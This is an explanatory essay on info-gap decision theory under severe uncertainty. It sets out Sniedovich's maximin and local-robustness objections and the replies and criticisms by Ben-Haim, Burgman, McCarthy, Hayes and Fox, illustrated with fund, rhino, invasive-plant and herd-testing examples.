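The requirement comes from outside the theory. Sometimes circumstances set it, as when a fund has to cover fixed pension payments. Otherwise the decision maker has to choose it, and Regan and colleagues see no need to do so before drawing the curves. Waiting lets her see how much robustness she would give up for a stricter requirement, but it also lets her pick the requirement that favours the option she already liked. The requirement matters least where the curves cross, because the options are about equally robust there. At a required return of 13, for example, the split fund's robustness is only 0.05 higher.

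Someone must also decide whose aims the requirement represents and how to measure success. In the rhino case, Regan and colleagues note that the agency paying for the recovery may value different things from the conservation manager, the governing party or the public. The options could rank differently depending on whether success is measured by the population's chance of survival, its expected minimum size or the money spent.

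The analyst also has to judge what shape the sets should have, and this choice can decide the result. If Ben-Haim had assumed smaller blemishes on the unpolished hole, its curve would have been steeper and the crossing would have come at a stress factor above 3.3. The choice is harder when a single h covers several kinds of error. Regan and colleagues applied the same percentage error to the probabilities of the threats and to the rhinos' chances of survival, although people may not guess both equally well. *Using information-gap decision theory for water resources planning under severe uncertainty* (Korteling, Dessai and Kapelan, 2012) applies the theory to water supply in England and Wales, where planners are unsure how climate change will affect local water and how local demand will develop. To put both on one scale, an analyst has to decide how large an error in demand counts as equal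 to a given error in supply.

Finally, the most robust option may not be robust enough, because the theory ranks the options but does not set a minimum robustness. A robustness of 4.44 is comfortable if past forecasts of the two returns missed by 1 or 2, and worrying if they missed by 10. At a requirement of 0.12, captive breeding is the most robust of the three options and tolerates errors of 22 per cent in numbers that the researchers assigned by subjective judgement. A manager could still reasonably decide that she needs a fourth option.

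## Sniedovich's objections: a maximin model, confined to the surroundings of an estimate

Sniedovich has raised two objections to info-gap theory since 2006. The first is that its decision rule is a special case of maximin, which Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s. The second is that searching outwards from a doubtful estimate cannot protect against severe uncertainty. The objections need separate answers because the first concerns the method's originality and the second its soundness.

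### The maximin objection

To illustrate Wald's rule, Sniedovich imagines a woman who finds four envelopes and may open only one. The first holds 201 or 202 dollars, the second exactly 200, the third between 10 and 786, and the fourth as little as 2 dollars or as much as 500 million. She has no idea how likely the amounts are. Under Wald's rule she opens the first envelope, because its smallest possible amount is the highest of the four. Many people would rather gamble on the 500 million, and Sniedovich accepts that the rule is extremely conservative.

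One can picture maximin as a game in which the decision maker moves first and an opponent, Nature, responds with whatever is worst for her. Sniedovich's 2007 proof describes a game of this kind whose solution is the info-gap choice:

1. The decision maker names an option q and a horizon h.
2. Nature chooses any value of u in U(h).
3. The decision maker receives h if R(q,u) ≥ r, and 0 if not.

If U(h) contains even one value of u at which q fails, Nature chooses it and the payoff is 0. The decision maker should therefore choose the largest h for which U(h) contains no such value, which is the robustness ĥ(q,r), and the option q that maximizes it.

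Suppose the fund's managers require a return of 10. If they name the 60/40 split and h = 7, they receive 7, because no pair of returns within 7 of the estimate takes the fund's return below 10. If they name h = 8, Nature can choose returns of (9.5, 9.5), and they receive nothing. They can secure at most 7.21 with the split and 6 with the first asset alone, so they choose the split.

The proof is correct. It contradicts Ben-Haim's statement in his 2006 book, quoted by Sniedovich, that info-gap theory is "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Ben-Haim attributes the difference to modelling uncertainty as an information gap instead of a probability, but Wald's rule does not need probabilities for the unknown quantity either.

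In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim argues that info-gap theory and min-max (the name for Wald's rule when the outcomes are losses) still differ in practice. To apply min-max, an analyst must know how large the error could be. Ben-Haim considers this the least reliable part of her knowledge, since someone unsure what is typical knows even less about extremes. To apply info-gap theory, she needs a performance requirement instead. A min-max analyst also minimizes the worst loss without asking whether it is acceptable. Analysts using the two methods can therefore reach different decisions from the same information.

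The fund illustrates this. If the managers believe that the returns lie within 5 of the estimate, the worst return is 11.6 for the 60/40 split and 11 for the first asset alone, so the split ranks higher under maximin on returns. But if they need a return of 14, the single asset ranks higher under robust satisficing, because its robustness is 2 and the split's is 1.66.

Sniedovich replies to this argument in a review on the website of his Info-Gap Center. He points out that two quadratic functions can have different values and both still be quadratic, so a model that gives different results from one maximin model may still be a maximin model. This seems right, because he and Ben-Haim are describing different maximin problems. In Ben-Haim's, the payoff is the return and the analyst fixes h beforehand, whereas in Sniedovich's the payoff is h itself, which the decision maker chooses.

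The proof therefore refutes the claim that info-gap is radically new, but it does not make the method less useful. We learn little about a method just from knowing that it is a maximin model, since even choosing the fund with the highest predicted return is a maximin problem in which the estimate is Nature's only possible move.

### When the two methods agree

Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, proved a closer connection that leaves the payoff unchanged. They compared info-gap theory with Γ-minimax, which extends Wald's rule to sets of probability distributions by choosing the option with the lowest maximum expected loss over the set.

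Troffaes and Gosling show that info-gap can select the same options as minimising the worst-case loss at a fixed horizon h. This happens when the info-gap requirement is set to the lowest worst-case loss that any option can achieve at h, provided the lowest worst-case loss starts to rise at a positive rate as soon as the horizon exceeds h.

For the two funds, the highest worst-case return at h = 5 is 11.6. If the managers require 11.6, the split has a robustness of 5 and the single asset 4.4, so both methods favour the split. If they require 14, the greatest robustness is 2. At h = 2 the worst-case returns are 14 for the single asset and 13.8 for the split, so both methods favour the single asset. The methods disagreed earlier because a horizon of 5 corresponds to a requirement of 11.6, not 14. In such cases, the choice between the methods depends in practice on whether the decision maker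 finds it easier to specify a limit on the error or a minimum outcome.

Minimax and info-gap theory can rank options differently when the worst-case loss jumps or stays level as the horizon of uncertainty, h, grows. In one of Troffaes and Gosling's examples, two options have worst-case losses of h and 1 + h up to a horizon of 1, after which both losses jump by 3. If the limit on the loss is 3, both options have a robustness of 1, but minimax picks the first, which has the smaller loss at every horizon. In another example, one option has a worst-case loss of zero up to a horizon of 1 and the other up to 2. At h = 1, minimax ranks them equally, while info-gap theory favours the second. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would agree with minimax in the first example and with info-gap theory in the second.

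They also used the methods to decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250 when nobody knows the probability that an animal is infected. Testing 10 animals is the most robust way to keep the expected cost below 3 million, and it does so for any infection probability up to about 0.0015. A Bayesian analysis with an average infection probability of 0.0016 also gives 10 as the best number to test.

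Another criterion, maximality, excludes an option only if some other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. At the same horizon, it allows any number of tests from 1 to 10. Troffaes and Gosling proved that, under a similar condition on the worst-case loss, every info-gap choice is maximal. So an analyst who rejects info-gap theory's way of choosing can still use its robustness curves to find some options worth considering.

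### Robustness around one point

Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory takes the worst case only from the surroundings of a single estimate. He stresses that his objection is not to its use of maximin.

*A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) shows that info-gap robustness is equivalent to the radius of stability, which is the radius of the largest ball around a reference point in which a condition holds throughout. For the 60/40 fund, the reference point is (16, 14), the condition is a return of at least 10, and the largest disc has a radius of 7.21. If the sets are ellipses, the analyst measures distance differently, but the idea is the same.

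Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, quotes a 1962 definition of the radius of stability as the largest circle in which a numerical formula remains stable. Control engineers use a similar measure for the size of the disturbance that can make a system unstable. Sniedovich accepts the radius of stability as a measure of resistance to small disturbances around a known value, but *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) objects to its use under severe uncertainty, where the reference point may be little more than a guess.

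He supports this with what he calls an invariance theorem. Suppose the greatest robustness of any option is ĥ. As long as the space of possibilities contains a set slightly larger than U(ĥ), enlarging that space never changes the answer, because the search stops at the first failure. The managers get the same 7.21 for the 60/40 fund whether returns can range from 0 to 30 or from minus a million to a million. Sniedovich concludes that the theory does not account for the severity of the uncertainty. Ben-Haim could describe the same property as an advantage, since an analyst can calculate robustness without knowing how large the error might be.

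A made-up case shows how ranking options by robustness can go wrong. An unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the estimate is 50. Option A fails only between 55 and 56, while option B succeeds only between 44 and 56. B has a robustness of 6 and A has a robustness of 5, yet B fails across 88 per cent of the range and A across only 1 per cent. If the estimate deserves little trust, preferring B is hard to defend. However, these percentages matter only if equal stretches of the range deserve equal weight, and Ben-Haim rejects the idea that a uniform distribution represents ignorance.

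The fund has no such isolated region of failure, but the ranking of the funds depends on the estimate. At a requirement of 10, the 60/40 split has a robustness of 7.21, compared with 4 for holding only the second asset. If the estimate is (10, 18) instead, the split's robustness falls to 4.44 and the second asset's rises to 8.

The new estimate lies 7.21 from the old one, at the edge of the disc that the split can tolerate. If the true returns were (10, 18), the split would earn 13.2 and still meet the requirement, but the managers would lose their reason for preferring it to the second asset. Robustness measures how large an error an option can tolerate before it fails, and a smaller error may change which option is the most robust.

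Sniedovich extends the point to other estimates. If the two estimated returns add up to 30, the best share for the first asset rises from 0 at an estimate of (10, 20) to 100 per cent at (20, 10). With an estimate of (20, 20), an even split is best, with a robustness of 14.14. He asks why managers who have no good reason to prefer one estimate to another should prefer the fund that goes with it. He suggests including the estimate in the symbol for robustness and calling the quantity robustness "in the neighborhood of" that estimate. This change would be sensible even for someone who rejects the rest of his argument.

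He also argues that concentrating on the estimate's surroundings is justified only if the estimate is good enough for them to matter most, in which case the uncertainty is not severe.

### Replies and independent criticism

Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, replies that an analyst has to act on the best models she has, since refusing to do so because they may be wrong would leave her paralysed. The horizon of uncertainty has no known upper limit, so the search isn't confined to small errors in advance. She has to judge whether the robustness is large or small. If it is large, she can be confident over a wide range of errors, and her confidence is limited to the neighbourhood of the estimate only if the robustness is small.

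This is a good answer when she has some standard for "large", such as the size of past errors. But then she is relying on a rough limit to the error, which is the kind of knowledge that info-gap theory was supposed to do without. The reply also does not justify ranking options by robustness when none of them is very robust. Ben-Haim's argument that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed does not help here, since it usually assumes a well-centred estimate.

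Mark Burgman, who co-wrote the rhino study, defends the local question. In a 2008 response, which Sniedovich (2008) quotes in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, he says that a conservation manager eventually has to buy the reserve or build the fence, and then wants to know how far reality can depart from her model before that decision fails to perform acceptably. Sniedovich answers that ecologists had recommended the method for finding robust decisions under severe uncertainty, a phrase in the title of the rhino study, rather than for checking decisions already made.

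In a 2014 letter to *Ecological Applications*, Burgman and Helen Regan argued that analysts often cannot guess probability distributions reliably, and that it may be more practical to put a horizon of uncertainty around a model and ask how far the ranking of decisions remains stable. But the analyst has to repeat the calculation to find out whether the ranking would hold under a different estimate.

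In *Response to Burgman and Regan*, Sniedovich (2014) denies that info-gap theory fills any gap, because maximin and the radius of stability were available decades earlier. He also rejects their description of the dispute as haggling over terminology. The wording matters because a manager who reads that a plan is robust to severe uncertainty may expect more than a guarantee around one estimate.

Some former users of the theory came to agree with much of this. McCarthy had published several info-gap papers, but by the time he wrote *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions* (2014), he thought the theory could handle less uncertainty than claimed. His example is a manager who must decide how long to search a site for an invasive plant. She is unsure how easily searchers will detect the plant and how much missing it will cost. The most robust search time changed with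 both the initial estimates and the formula for widening the intervals around them.

McCarthy argues that an analyst who uses info-gap theory still has to make the difficult guesses, because an info-gap model needs much the same inputs as a probability distribution, namely a central value and a description of the spread around it. This is a little too strong, because one info-gap model can suit many distributions, as the fund's circles do. But the analyst still has to choose the centre and the shape.

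In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed how ecologists had used the theory and identified four concerns: sensitivity to the initial estimate, the local nature of the analysis, arbitrary choices in setting up the error model, and ad hoc appeals to plausibility. An analyst makes such an appeal if she first assumes that she cannot say which errors are plausible, then calls a level of robustness reassuring because larger errors seem implausible.

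Hayes and colleagues also found that ecological studies dealt almost only with uncertain parameters. Most ignored the possibility that the model had the wrong structure or that errors in different parameters were related, although these uncertainties can be just as severe. This is a criticism of the applications more than the theory, since an info-gap model can represent uncertain functions as well as numbers. Hayes and colleagues advise against using the method by default, though they do not reject it outright, and ask future users to explain why it should give useful insight in their case.

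Hayes and McCarthy had written a 2007 info-gap paper with Ben-Haim and David Fox, the lead author. Fox also changed his mind. In a 2014 essay that the Info-Gap Center reprints, he says that nothing is fundamentally wrong with the theory, but that it is little more than a formal sensitivity analysis. He would like to see case studies in which info-gap analysis led to better decisions than traditional methods would have. That seems the right test, and the rhino study does not meet it because its numbers are illustrative.

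### The cost of a global analysis

The main positions have changed little. A 2019 chapter by Ben-Haim still presents info-gap theory as a method for deep uncertainty that does not assume knowledge of a worst case. In a 2022 review of the chapter, Sniedovich complains that Ben-Haim still disputes the maximin result and ignores the radius of stability. Sniedovich accepts in *Review 3 2022* that radius-of-stability models are very useful for local analysis. But for severe uncertainty, he says, the analyst should examine the whole space of possibilities, or a sample large enough to represent it.

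This is easy when there are few possibilities. If the only uncertainty about McCarthy's invasive plant is whether it is present, the manager has two cases to consider. Under Wald's rule, she searches as if the plant were certainly present. She would search for less time if she instead minimized her greatest regret. Regret here is the difference between her expected cost and the lowest she could have achieved had she known the truth.

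If the two assets' returns can fall without limit, every fund can lose any amount, so the managers have no worst returns to compare. Sniedovich correctly points out that some reward functions have a worst value even over an unbounded space, but the fund's return has none. The managers therefore need to set bounds on the returns to use maximin. If both returns can lie anywhere from 0 to 30, every fund has the same worst return of 0, and maximin gives no guidance. If the lowest possible returns are 6 for the first asset and 9 for the second, the maximin choice is to put everything in the second. The choice now depends on the bounds as heavily as it previously depended on the estimate.

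The managers could use scenarios instead. Suppose they still require 10 and are comparing the 60/40 split with the second asset alone. Both pass if the returns are (16, 14), (10, 18) or (20, 20). At (5, 15), the split earns 9 and fails, while the second asset passes. At (20, 5), the split earns 14 and passes, while the second asset fails. If the managers include both of the last two scenarios, each option fails once, and they have to decide which failure should count for more. That requires weights, and weights based on how likely each scenario is would be probabilities.
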